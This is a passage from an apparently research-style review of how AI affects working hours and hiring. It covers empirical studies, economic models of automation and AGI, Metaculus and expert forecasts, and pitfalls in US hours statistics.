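Ahn and Carollo found a similar pattern in the household survey, which includes part-timers. Between late 2022 and May 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 1.4 points in the most exposed occupations and by about 0.4 in the two least exposed groups. Most of the difference arose because unemployed people in exposed occupations took longer to find work, while job losses rose only slightly. From 2025 on, people who stayed with the same employer in highly exposed jobs also reported more changes in their duties. This matches the Danish finding that employers gave people new tasks without changing their hours. Hiring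 in exposed occupations began to recover somewhat in the first half of 2026.

The unemployment rate for new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The fall in hiring for junior jobs exposed to AI is one plausible reason that young college-educated men have lost much of their advantage in the job market.

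The strongest evidence against blaming AI for the fall in young workers' employment comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell there too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If chatbots were replacing junior staff, the losses should be concentrated where workers use chatbots most.

The Danish result doesn't rule out an effect of AI on hiring. A firm may hold off on hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon, even if its current staff barely use it. In that case, firms that have adopted AI and firms that haven't would both hire less. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since then.

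Studies of unemployment disagree even when they use the same American survey. The Budget Lab at Yale, cited in Ahn and Carollo's review of earlier work, found in 2025 that exposure had no relationship to recent changes in employment or unemployment, though the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past. By contrast, economists at the St. Louis Fed found some evidence that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations between 2022 and 2025. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes an analysis in which unemployment rose less in exposed occupations. Brookings also cites evidence that job postings in these occupations began falling in 2022; ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November.

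### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from treating exposure as use. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured how many people in each occupation use generative AI and found that exposure scores explain only some of the variation. A St. Louis Fed column on the same research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80 percent of occupations, but at least half do in only 40 percent.

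Low use of AI makes any effect on hours hard to find. Suppose half the people in an occupation use AI and save 3 percent of their time, as in Denmark. If they took all of that time off, the occupation's average week would shrink by 1.5 percent, or 36 minutes of a 40-hour week. If they took off only a tenth of it, the average would fall by less than four minutes.

The studies also differ in whom they compare. Humlum and Vestergaard compare users with nonusers in the same occupation, so they could miss a hiring freeze that affects both. The American studies compare occupations with each other, so some other shock to office jobs can look like an effect of AI. The results also depend on how researchers group workers. Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group is 4 percent of the labor force, and an average over a fifth of all workers could easily hide harm to that group.

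| | Data | Latest data | Hours in exposed jobs | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | US time diaries | 2023 | 1 to 4 hours a week longer | No clear effect |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish tax records | December 2024 | No change for AI users, to within 2 percent | No difference at workplaces that encourage AI |
| Dominski and Lee | US household survey | March 2025 | 10 to 20 minutes a week shorter, weak evidence | Lower, with higher unemployment |
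| Ahn and Carollo | US household survey | May 2026 | Lead over other jobs down 8 minutes | Slower hiring, little change in job loss |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payroll records, full-time workers only | June 2026 | Not measured | Fewer young people hired |

The table lists the studies by how recent their data are. The claim of much longer days comes from the oldest data, and the weakness in hiring is clearest in the newest. The studies suggest that AI has so far affected who gets hired more than how long people work. There is good evidence that hiring of young people has slowed in exposed jobs, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason, though the link between slower hiring and automated tasks makes AI a serious candidate.

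The shortfall in jobs for young workers in exposed occupations would be too small to stand out in national hours data, even if AI caused all of it. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. A 21-point difference in growth for those exposed young workers equals at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample, well under the 3 percent fall in American hours per adult between 2019 and 2022. The shortfall would lower the employment rate and leave hours per worker almost unchanged.

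## What do economic theories predict AI will do to hours?

AI's measured effects on working hours are still small, so predictions about much more capable systems have to rely on theory. Some theories predict that the workweek will shrink by a few minutes a year, and others that paid work will nearly disappear. They disagree mostly about income. AI could raise hourly pay, as earlier technologies did, or lower it. It could also give people money they don't have to work for, or take over nearly every task. Who owns the AI matters in all four cases, though economists don't always state their assumptions about ownership.

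### AI as ordinary productivity growth

If AI raises output per hour the way electricity and computers did, the past offers a direct forecast. The elasticity of −0.15 that Andreescu and colleagues estimated from two centuries of data turns any rise in productivity into a new workweek. Starting from the 38 hours in the US household survey,

*new week = 38 × (new output per hour ÷ old output per hour)^(−0.15)*

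Their estimates run from about −0.12 to −0.18, and the table shows how much that range matters.

| | Elasticity −0.12 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week if output per hour doubles | 35.0 hours | 34.2 hours | 33.5 hours |
| Week if output per hour rises tenfold | 28.8 hours | 26.9 hours | 25.1 hours |
| Rise needed for a 15-hour week | 2,300-fold | 490-fold | 175-fold |

With the central elasticity of −0.15, doubling output per hour cuts working hours by about 10 percent, and a tenfold rise cuts them by 29 percent. The choice of elasticity hardly matters for a doubling, since the highest and lowest estimates give workweeks only an hour and a half apart. It matters much more for Keynes's fifteen-hour week. Reaching that would take a rise of (38 ÷ 15) to the power of 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 490-fold, and a small change in the elasticity changes that exponent a lot. With the −0.08 that fits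 the years since 1980, it would take a 110,000-fold rise. World output per hour has grown about 24-fold since 1800, so both rises are far outside the range of the data.

At 2 percent annual productivity growth, this elasticity implies that the workweek shrinks by about seven minutes a year and reaches fifteen hours after more than 300 years. If AI sped growth up tenfold, to 20 percent a year, the workweek would shrink by about an hour in the first year and reach fifteen hours in 34 years.

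This forecast holds only if workers receive the gains from AI through their pay, rather than the gains going to AI's owners. Workers did roughly share in productivity gains this way over most of the period used for the estimate. But if output per hour doubled while the labor share (the part of national income paid for work) fell from 60 to 30 percent, average hourly pay would not change. Workers then could not cut their hours without earning less.

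Andreescu and colleagues regard their elasticity as largely political and warn against applying it mechanically. In their central scenario, output per hour reaches about €100 in every country by 2100, compared with a world average of €16 now. Based on the elasticity alone, that sixfold rise would cut hours by 24 percent. But they argue that so much growth would be ecologically viable only if hours fell much more, by about as much as between 1860 and 1980, when hours per head fell 41 percent.

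### Money without a raise

AI could also raise people's incomes without their working more, through dividends on shares they own or government transfers. Their hourly pay doesn't change, so only the income effect applies. Lottery prizes come closest to an experiment on this effect, because chance decides who gets the money.

*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) found that lottery winners in Sweden cut their earnings modestly, but immediately and permanently. Its calculations imply that people earn about 11 cents less over a lifetime for each extra dollar of unearned income. The published version puts the figure at 17 cents for a 20-year-old and 4 cents for a 60-year-old, who has fewer working years left. An early draft, *The Effect of Wealth on Household Labor Supply* (2013), reports that some winners worked less, others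 stopped working, and the effect lasted more than ten years.

American lottery winners respond far more than Swedish ones. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) found that each extra dollar of unearned income reduced a household's earnings by about 50 cents. The household also paid 10 cents less tax on its earnings, so it had 60 cents more to spend. The American figure is higher partly because it includes spouses. But Swedish spouses cut back less than the winners did, so including them would raise the Swedish figure from 11 cents to less than 22 cents. The rest of the gap must come from differences between the two countries or the two methods.

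To turn these estimates into hours, suppose a single person earns $30 an hour and works 38 hours a week for 50 weeks, making $57,000 a year. This person starts to receive a yearly AI dividend and adjusts only by changing hours.

| Yearly AI dividend | Week, Swedish estimate | Week, American estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 37.1 hours | 34 hours |
| $57,000 | 33.8 hours | 19 hours |

Doubling this person's hourly pay would also bring in an extra $57,000 if their hours stayed the same, but the historical elasticity predicts that their week would fall to 34.2 hours. A dividend of the same size should shorten the week by more, because it doesn't raise the pay lost by taking time off. Under the American estimate, the dividend shortens the week by five times as much as the raise does, while under the Swedish estimate the two reductions are nearly equal. A fifteen-hour week would take a dividend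 of about $69,000 a year under the American estimate and $314,000 under the Swedish one.

Lottery prizes are an imperfect guide to the effects of a dividend for everyone because a winner's neighbors haven't won anything. If friends and relatives also had more free time, time off might be more attractive. But if everyone spent more, people might feel they needed to spend more too, and the taxes that funded the dividend would lower take-home pay. Golosov and colleagues therefore combined their estimates with a model of taxes and lifetime choices to put bounds on the effect of a universal basic income.

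A government also has to collect the money for a dividend. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares a country that is home to AI's owners with one that pays foreign owners to use it. In the simulation, about an eighth of the importing country's output leaves as license fees, and taxes on corporate profits, robots or AI usage collect little of that money. Only a tax on AI revenue where customers pay, or on the fee as it crosses the border, taxes it effectively. If the fee grows as AI does more of the work, it roughly doubles, to a quarter of output.

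In a country that produces $60,000 per person, an eighth of output is $7,500 each. Sharing it evenly would shorten the week in the example by between half an hour and two and a half hours. If the money stayed abroad, it would not change hours.

### When pay falls

Wages can rise while labor's share of income falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy, wages are highest at a labor share that depends only on capital per worker. Above that level, more automation raises wages even as it reduces labor's share. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialized countries are above it, and that the falling labor share accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

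Whether this continues depends on how easily AI can replace people. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of AI to labor that firms use when the relative cost of the two changes by one percent. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labor's share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above one divided by the share of income earned by capital other than AI. If that share is a third, the wage threshold is 3. More AI would then raise wages but lower labor's share if the elasticity is between 1 and 3, and lower both if it is above 3.

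Some people respond to lower pay by working longer. If the historical elasticity also holds when pay falls, a 25 percent pay cut would lengthen a 38-hour week to 39.7 hours. The increase is larger for people who have to cover a fixed minimum of spending. With the $200 weekly minimum used earlier to explain why hours level off, a worker whose pay drops from $20 to $15 an hour would go from 40 hours a week to just over 43.

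Samothrakis (2018), in *Viewpoint*, expects longer hours to be the main response until machines can replace people entirely and cheaply. Samothrakis argues that people without land to farm or unions to protect them can compete with machines only by working longer, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. The comparison with early factories is fair, but the paper's claim that hours have been rising again since 1980 is weak, because American hours per worker have shown no trend and European hours have kept falling.

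In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), automation can reduce total hours by leading some people to stop working. The paper models a region in which each person either has a job or doesn't, and takes one only if the wage covers their personal cost of working, such as child care and commuting. Suppose five people need at least $12, $15, $18, $21 and $24 an hour to make a job worthwhile. At $25 an hour, all five work. If automation pushes the wage down to $20, two of them stop, and the other three work the same hours as before. Part of the gain from automation never reaches local people because the AI supplier is outside the region and some owners of local firms live elsewhere.

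In that model, income from other sources has no effect on whether people work, which is hard to reconcile with the lottery evidence. Someone with a pension or a well-paid partner can more easily afford to turn down a $20 job than someone with rent due. A pay cut would therefore probably polarize hours, with people who have other resources more likely to quit and the rest more likely to work longer. Suppose 80 of a town's 100 adults work 38 hours a week. If a 25 percent pay cut leads ten of them to quit and the other 70 to work 39.7 hours, the average workweek rises while hours per adult fall by 9 percent.

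If demand for labor has fallen and many workers want longer hours, pay has to fall further before firms will take the extra hours. People who leave work have the opposite effect, keeping wages for those who stay higher than they would otherwise be.

### Old work shrinks before new work appears

The forecasts so far compare the economy before and after AI. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model the transition, when firms already need fewer hours to make their existing products but the new products that will employ people aren't ready. The computer era followed this pattern. Between 1978 and 1998, American firms already operating in 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs on net, while firms that entered later came to supply 42 percent of payroll jobs.

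Their model has four parts:

1. A firm gives a task to AI if the computing power, plus the human time for checking and correcting the result, costs less than paying a person to do it. This reduces the hired hours behind each unit of output.
2. Cheaper production lets firms sell more, which brings some hours back. Firms need time to find customers and expand, so half of the gap between current and desired output closes in about three and a half years.
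3. AI makes it easier to start new products. Founders do most of the early work in their own time, which doesn't count as hired hours. Products need paid staff once they are on the market.
4. Households decide how many hours to work by weighing their pay against what they can already afford.

Esposito and Zhang then suppose that AI becomes 50 percent more efficient in its use of computing power and that starting a project takes 25 percent less effort. If both changes happen immediately, hired hours drop by 4.6 percent and real pay by 9 percent, and hours take three years to recover. If the efficiency gain spreads over seven years, roughly the speed of adoption so far, hours fall by at most 0.23 percent. If the loss were shared equally among people working 38 hours a week, each would lose an hour and three quarters a week in the sudden case and about five minutes at most in the gradual one.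 American payroll data through early 2026 rule out the sudden drop but can't distinguish the gradual one from no effect.

After fifteen years, hired hours are about 0.3 percent higher than at the start in both versions. That long-run result comes from the household's decision, which reduces to a short formula:

*change in hours = 0.5 × (change in pay − 0.6 × change in consumption)*

In the simplest version of the model, where existing products expand without delay, pay rises 4.4 percent and consumption 6.5 percent over fifteen years. Converted to logarithms so that they add up correctly, these changes are 4.32 and 6.31, and hours rise by 0.5 × (4.32 − 0.6 × 6.31), or 0.27 percent.

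The 0.6 measures the strength of the income effect, and whether hours rise or fall depends on it. Esposito and Zhang chose it to lie between the Swedish and American lottery estimates. But if pay and consumption both rose by one percent, their formula would make hours rise by 0.2 percent, while historically hours fell by about 0.15 percent for each one percent rise in productivity. When they set the number to 1, so that equal growth in pay and consumption leaves hours unchanged, hours end up 0.57 percent lower. Hours fall because the household in the model owns the firms and the suppliers of computing power, so its consumption grows faster than its pay. People who own neither would not see this fall in hours.

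The model also counts only total paid hours, not how they are divided among people. A 4.6 percent loss could mean shorter weeks for everyone or layoffs for a few.

### When machines can do nearly everything

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do every cognitive task a person can, and some economists include physical tasks as well. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, represents its arrival, followed soon by capable robots, with one change to a standard formula. Output now depends on technology, capital and labor, *Y = A × F(K, L)*. With AGI it becomes

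*Y = A × F(K, L + M)*

where *M* is the number of machines that can do human work. People and machines simply add up, so an hour of human work is worth only what the equivalent machine time is worth. Labor was expensive for the past two centuries because firms couldn't manufacture more of it, and that would no longer be true.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, trace the path to that point. They rank all tasks by the computing power needed to do them, and AI takes them over from the easiest up. Each task needs the others, so at first automation raises pay, because machines make plenty of everything except the part only people can do. As fewer human tasks remain, the same number of workers crowd into them. Labor stops being scarce once the automated share of tasks passes a threshold that depends on the ratio of capital to labor:

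*threshold = (K ÷ L) ÷ (1 + K ÷ L)*

The threshold is one half if there is as much capital as labor, and ten elevenths, or about 91 percent, if there is ten times as much. In one example with ten times as much capital, pay climbs to almost seven times its original level by the time machines do about 82 percent of tasks. It then falls by 85 percent, back to what workers earned with no automation, though output has risen elevenfold.

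In practice capital also grows, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. If some tasks can never be automated and automation is slow enough, wages rise forever. If AI can do everything within five or twenty years, output grows up to ten times faster than normal but wages collapse. They also simulate a burst of automation that leaves many harder tasks unautomated, in which wages collapse and then recover once investment catches up. Wages would also keep growing if society chose to reserve enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges.

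Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay but not about labor's share of income. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy must expand in order to grow, from supplementary work, which it doesn't need to expand. Bottlenecks probably include energy, food and science, but not hospitality or live performance. As computing power becomes abundant, AI takes on all of the bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work.

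Pay then depends on the cost of replacing the worker. If it takes $50 of computing power to reproduce an hour of a nurse's work, a nurse can earn up to $50 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Total income keeps growing with computing power, so labor's share shrinks toward zero.

Restrepo still finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they must earn at least that much in the economy with AI. The argument depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or energy, its workers would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Korinek and Suh likewise find that such scarce resources can make wages fall further. Restrepo's result also applies only to workers' total earnings, so pay for a particular skill can still drop suddenly when computing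 power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms.

A reply, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), drops the assumption that all kinds of work are equally hard to automate. Moving around and handling objects feel easy to people but can take far more computation than mathematics. If there isn't enough computing power to automate physical tasks, people could go on doing them for a long time, and labor's share of income could stay above zero. Employment would then depend on how many office workers could move into care, construction or repair, and on how much of that work customers wanted.

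### Fewer jobs or less pay per job

Total labor income can disappear without surviving jobs paying badly. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat a job as a bundle of core tasks and assume that an employer needs a person until AI can do every one of them. If AI can do a share *β* of all tasks, and a job has *τ* core tasks spread at random among them, then

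*share of such jobs still held by people = 1 − β^τ*

| Share of tasks AI can do | Jobs with 1 core task still human | Jobs with 10 core tasks still human |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% |

Jobs with many tasks survive much longer, but near full automation their number also falls in proportion to the tasks left. As automation rises from 99 to 99.9 percent of tasks, the number of tasks that need people falls to a tenth, and so does the number of jobs. All else equal, total labor income also falls to a tenth, so income per remaining job doesn't change. If AI also makes the remaining workers more productive, income per job can rise while total labor income goes to zero. The table probably overstates how many jobs survive, because AI tends to master related tasks together, which would make whole jobs disappear sooner.

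Edhan and Hellman's model predicts income per job, but it has no workweek, so it doesn't predict hours per job. One person could work a surviving job for 38 hours a week, or three people could share it. If employers keep the standard week, the employment rate collapses while hours per worker hardly move. If people share the jobs, the employment rate holds up better and the week becomes very short. The prediction of steady income per job also assumes that total human labor doesn't shrink along with the jobs. If people who lose their jobs stop working, income per surviving job falls unless higher productivity or more capital makes up for it.

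In Edhan and Hellman's model, workers, owners of capital and owners of AI have separate incomes, so a worker who loses a job has no income from AI to fall back on. They focus mainly on "breakaway", the point when the two groups of owners have enough savings to pay for further automation. Breakaway can happen while people still do much of the work.

### Where the elasticity stops being a guide

Neither Korinek and Suh nor Restrepo predicts hours, because both fix the amount of labor people supply. The historical elasticity of −0.15 doesn't give a clear prediction either, because once output per hour and hourly pay separate, it's unclear which of them the elasticity applies to. In the example with ten times as much capital as labor, output per hour of human work rises elevenfold, so applying the elasticity to output per hour gives a week of 26.5 hours. But hourly pay ends where it began, so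 applying it to pay gives 38 hours. For most of the past two centuries the choice made little difference, because pay and output per hour rose together.

In that economy capital earns ten dollars for every dollar of wages, so the effect on hours depends on who owns the capital. Korinek and Suh model a single household that owns everything, which is equivalent to giving everyone an equal share. A worker earning $57,000 would then receive another $570,000 a year from capital. Even at the Swedish rate, where each extra dollar of income reduces earnings by 11 cents, that would cut earnings by more than $57,000, so this person would stop working. A worker who owned nothing would have only the $57,000 in wages and every reason to keep working 38 hours. No lottery study covers a whole country living on incomes that large, so the prediction of zero hours is an extrapolation, but who owns the capital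 could plausibly, on its own, change the average week by tens of hours.

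## What do forecasters expect, and which hours figures could mislead them?

Almost any workweek is theoretically possible once AI becomes very capable, but some people have made numerical forecasts. The most specific come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast future events and be scored on their accuracy. On December 5, 2026, the median forecasts on its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) were an average US workweek of 38.0 hours in 2030 and 36.5 in 2035.

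| Average US workweek, hours | Median, June 2026 | Median, December 2026 | Middle half of the December forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 36.3 to 39.9 |
| 2035 | 35.5 | 36.5 | 31.6 to 38.8 |

The last column gives the range with a 50% chance of containing the right answer, according to the combined forecast. Forecasts for 2035 have risen since the hub opened, when Metaculus reported that people expected a 34-hour week. That question had 31 forecasters in June and 47 in December, so part of the rise may come from newcomers rather than people changing their minds.

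### A familiar rate of decline

A fall from 38 hours to 36.5 in ten years works out as

*(36.5 ÷ 38)^(1/10) = 0.996*

or 0.4 percent a year. The World Economic Forum column put the postwar average across rich countries at 0.45 percent, so the forecast is ordinary by international standards. It would still be a break for the United States, where the household survey's average has stayed a little under 40 hours for decades. Even the payroll week of production and nonsupervisory workers, which has fallen, was 35.2 hours in 1980 according to the Economic Report of the President's *Hours and earnings in private nonagricultural industries, 1980–2025* (2026) and 33.8 in May 2026. That is a decline of about 0.1 percent a year.

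Most of the forecast decline also comes after 2030. Americans at work averaged 38.3 hours a week in 2025, so the median forecast implies a drop of about a quarter of an hour by 2030 and another hour and a half by 2035. The second drop is about 0.8 percent a year, close to the postwar pace in France and Germany.

Forecasters see a one-in-four chance that the work week in 2035 will be shorter than 31.6 hours, which would require a fall of 1.9 percent a year. By comparison, Europe's work year shrank by about 1.4 percent a year between 1913 and 1929, one of the fastest declines on record. Forecasters also see a one-in-four chance that the week will be longer than 38.8 hours, which is longer than today's.

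Forecasters on the hub also expect output per hour to rise 27.5 percent between 2025 and 2035. With the historical elasticity of −0.15, that alone would shorten a 38.3-hour week to 36.9 hours. The median forecast of 36.5 hours could therefore look like a continuation of the historical pattern, in which people take part of their growing income as time off.

But forecasters on the same hub expect the median hourly wage to rise only 3 percent over the decade, presumably after inflation. If hours fall as pay rises, a 3 percent raise would shorten the week by about ten minutes. Together, the wage and hours forecasts imply that the typical worker would earn about 2 percent less a week in 2035 than in 2025, despite the large rise in productivity. That looks more like weak demand for labor than chosen leisure, though it combines medians from separate questions that different people answered.

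Forecasters also expect 2.2 percent fewer people to have jobs in 2035 than in 2025. Together with the shorter week, that would cut total hours by about 7 percent, with two thirds of the loss coming from shorter weeks. The split is closer to even when measured against the 3 percent employment growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects. Either split would be unusual for the United States, where lower employment accounted for most of the hours lost after the financial crisis, and AI-exposed jobs have so far seen less hiring and little change in the workweek. Forecasters may be overestimating how much American employers will shorten weeks and underestimating how many jobs they will cut.

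It is unknown how much of the shorter week forecasters attribute to AI, because Metaculus doesn't ask how hours would change if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. It does ask this about employment, and the median forecast for 2035 is then a gain of 0.7 percent instead of a loss of 2.2 percent. Metaculus also acknowledges that these questions look further ahead than most of the questions behind its forecasters' track record.

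### Which workweek?

The hub's forecasts start from 38 hours, which matches the household survey and is nearly four hours above the payroll figure. They almost certainly refer to the household measure, so comparing them with a different series will misstate the change in hours, sometimes even its direction. The lowest figure in the table comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average Weekly Hours of Production and Nonsupervisory Employees, Total Private* (2026).

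| US series | Recent level | What 36.5 hours in 2035 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Household survey, people who usually work full time | 41.9 (2025) | 5.4 hours less |
| Household survey, everyone at work | 38.3 (2025) | 1.8 hours less |
| Payroll survey, all private employees | 34.4 (November 2026) | 2.1 hours more |
| Payroll survey, production and nonsupervisory workers | 33.8 (May 2026) | 2.7 hours more |

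An August 2026 column on the four-day week stated that Americans averaged 38 hours a week in 1950 and average 34 today (Fortune, 2026). The 34-hour figure is the payroll level. A reader who compares it with the Metaculus forecast would wrongly conclude that forecasters expect people to work two and a half hours more a week in 2035 than today.

The same problem affects an older question, Metaculus' *How many hours will the average American employee work per week* (2019), which has a median of about 31 hours for 2030. The title does not specify a survey. Reaching 31 hours would require a drop of more than seven hours in about four years on the household measure, and more than three on the payroll measure. The closest official series, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics derives by converting paid hours into worked hours, stood at 32.7 in late 2023 and would still have to fall by about 5 percent.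 Some of the predictions may also be years old. It is a mistake to read the gap between 31 and 38 as a disagreement about AI.

By contrast, Metaculus' *What will be the U.S. average weekly hours of all employees* (2019) specifies the private payroll series, so forecasters know which data to study. Its median forecast for October 2025 was 34.2 hours.

The household and payroll series differ in trend as well as level, so subtracting four hours from a household forecast does not convert it into a payroll one. Researchers at the Bureau of Labor Statistics tried to rebuild the payroll series from household data by counting jobs and leaving out workers the payroll series omits. According to IZA World of Labor, this reproduced the level of the payroll series but not its long decline, and the researchers could explain only part of the difference. Low response rates may contribute. When IZA World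 of Labor examined the payroll survey, only about a third of its firms answered the questions on hours, and no outside figures exist to check the rest.

Some headline figures about hours estimate how much work could be automated, rather than how long people will work. McKinsey, a consulting firm, estimates that automation could absorb half of US work hours by 2035, as Estrada (2026) reports in *McKinsey*, an article in Fortune. People may do other work with the freed time, so this is not a forecast of a 19-hour workweek. The same article reports that roughly 11 million workers may need new occupations, about 7 percent of the people at work in 2025.

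### Fewer people in the labor force

Another large set of forecasts covers how many people will work, but not how many hours. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate prediction records. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran the project with an economist from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. One question was about the labor force participation rate for everyone aged 16 and over, which was 62 percent in February 2026.

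| Economists' median forecast of participation | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| All things considered | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| If AI progress is slow | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 59.3% | 55.0% |

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 gave this a 14 percent chance, but AI has advanced quickly since then, so the estimate may already be out of date.

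Given such capable machines, 55 percent is a mild forecast. The other groups' medians for the same scenario were similar, from 54 to about 58 percent. Economists who expected only modest growth from AI often argued that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and the personal computer did. The forecasts were also very uncertain. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' ranges for 2050 under rapid progress, they found a one-in-ten chance that participation would be below 45 percent and a one-in-ten chance that it would be above 64 percent.

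Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the seven-point fall to AI, equivalent to about 10 million jobs. They get this from the gap between the rapid and slow scenarios:

*59.2 − 55.0 = 4.2 points*

The calculation attributes the slow scenario entirely to aging and other trends unrelated to AI. But the US Congressional Budget Office projects that participation will average 62.1 percent between 2046 and 2050, almost three points above the economists' slow scenario. Either the economists expect aging to lower participation more than the Office does, or they think even slow AI progress will push some people out of work. In the second case, AI accounts for more than half of the fall.

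The participation rate also may not fall when people lose jobs, because it includes people who are looking for work. The forecast of 55 percent participation is consistent with 52.8 percent of adults being employed if the unemployment rate is 4 percent, or 49.5 percent if it is 10 percent.

### Second jobs and missing vacations

The payroll survey divides hours by jobs, so its average can fall even when nobody works fewer hours. Suppose 100 people each have one 40-hour job, and ten of them lose that job to software and replace it with two 20-hour jobs. Everyone still works 40 hours, so the household survey would show no change. The payroll survey would count 110 jobs for the same 4,000 hours, an average of 36.4. A forecaster could easily mistake that for a shorter workweek, when ten people have changed jobs and probably lost pay and benefits.

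After the pandemic, hours fell in the household survey but not in the payroll survey. Fortune (2023) reported in April that the economists Abraham and Rendell had found the household drop and could attribute no more than about a tenth of it to long Covid. Payroll hours were above their pre-pandemic level at the time, partly because the payroll survey measures hours per job.

The household survey also measures second jobs poorly. About 5 to 6 percent of its workers report more than one job, compared with 10 to 11 percent in time diaries. One person often answers for the whole household and may not know about a relative's few hours of weekend work. People also overstate the hours of the second jobs they do report, giving about 14 a week compared with 9 in the diaries. These errors nearly cancel today, but they might not if many more people took on small jobs.

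Holidays create a different error, an overestimate of annual hours. The household survey uses the week of the 12th to avoid holidays, and people work longer in that week than in the rest of the month. Multiplying 38.3 hours by 52 gives 1,992 hours a year, about 200 more than the Penn World Table's estimate for 2023.

The choice of week matters because people could take their gains from AI as vacation. If every American got two more weeks off a year, annual hours would fall by about 77, the same as cutting the workweek by an hour and a half. That equals the whole decline between the forecasts for 2030 and 2035. But the household average would hardly change, because it covers only people who worked during the survey week and so leaves out anyone who was away for all of it.

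Occasionally a holiday falls in the survey week and makes the month's figure misleadingly low. In 2026, Labor Day fell on September 7, in the same week as the 12th, so people who had that Monday off reported a short week. The 2025 annual average is also missing October, because the federal government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting that month's household data.

Comparisons between countries need even more care. The European average of 32.9 hours for 2019 includes people who had a job but did no work in the survey week, while the American average of 38.3 excludes them. Part of the apparent gap of more than five hours therefore comes from this difference in who is counted.

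### Dark leisure

Forecasters on Metaculus raise a problem that no official series solves. Workers who finish early thanks to AI may stay at their desks, or logged in at home, and do something else, which some call "dark leisure". They often have little reason to tell their employer about the time they have saved, since they might be given more work.

Fortune (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 knowledge workers that Zoom ran with the polling firm Morning Consult. Among those who used AI, 76 percent reported saving at least half an hour a day and 43 percent an hour or more, and many spent the time on errands, gym classes or a proper lunch. Zoom sells AI tools for offices, so it has an interest in reporting large savings. Half an hour a day is 2.5 hours a week, about twice the average saving that Danish chatbot users reported to their national statistics agency.

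Even so, the amounts are large enough to matter. About 15 percent of American workers used AI daily in May 2026, and the median forecast on the Metaculus hub is 67 percent by 2035. If all of them hid the savings from interviewers and employers, the average workweek would contain this much dark leisure:

| | 15% use AI daily | 67% use AI daily |
|---|---|---|
| Users save 72 minutes a week (Danish survey) | 11 minutes | 48 minutes |
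| Users save 2.5 hours a week (Zoom survey) | 22 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |

In the last case, time spent working would fall by nearly as much as the median forecast for 2035, while the reported workweek stayed at 38.3 hours. People who expect a lot of dark leisure should therefore predict a longer official workweek than people who don't, even if the two groups agree about what AI will do.

These are upper limits because many workers use the time for other tasks. The Korean and Danish surveys give conflicting evidence on how many do, and the time diaries that Jiang and colleagues used, which are less reliable on this point, suggest longer workdays. *What if AI just makes us work harder?* (Harford, 2026) discusses research in which AI made it so easy to start a task that people slipped bits of work into their former breaks. For salaried staff, the payroll data would show neither the hidden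 leisure nor this extra work.

Hidden changes in working time also distort measured productivity. A salaried analyst who finishes 40 hours of work in 30 produces a third more per hour of actual work but no more per paid hour. If the analyst instead answers emails through lunch and gets more done, measured productivity rises, although part of the gain came from extra work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its productivity figures for paid leave but not for off-the-clock work by salaried staff. About 30 percent of production and nonsupervisory workers are on a salary, so the problem extends beyond managers. Errors in either hours or output per hour will affect an elasticity that links the two.

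Of the three kinds of survey, time diaries are the most likely to catch dark leisure, because a gym class at two in the afternoon gets its own entry. But the American sample is too small to track one group of occupations closely.

### An average that rises when people lose their jobs

Changes in who is working can mislead a forecaster more than errors in measuring hours can. When part-timers lose their jobs, as in the town example, the average week can lengthen while total hours fall.

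The change in the average follows a simple rule:

*change = (people who leave ÷ people who stay) × (old average − average hours of those who leave)*

Suppose 80 people work 40 hours a week and 20 people work 20, for an average of 36. If the 20 part-timers lose their jobs, the average rises to 40 hours, while total hours fall by 11 percent. The average falls if the people who leave worked more hours than average.

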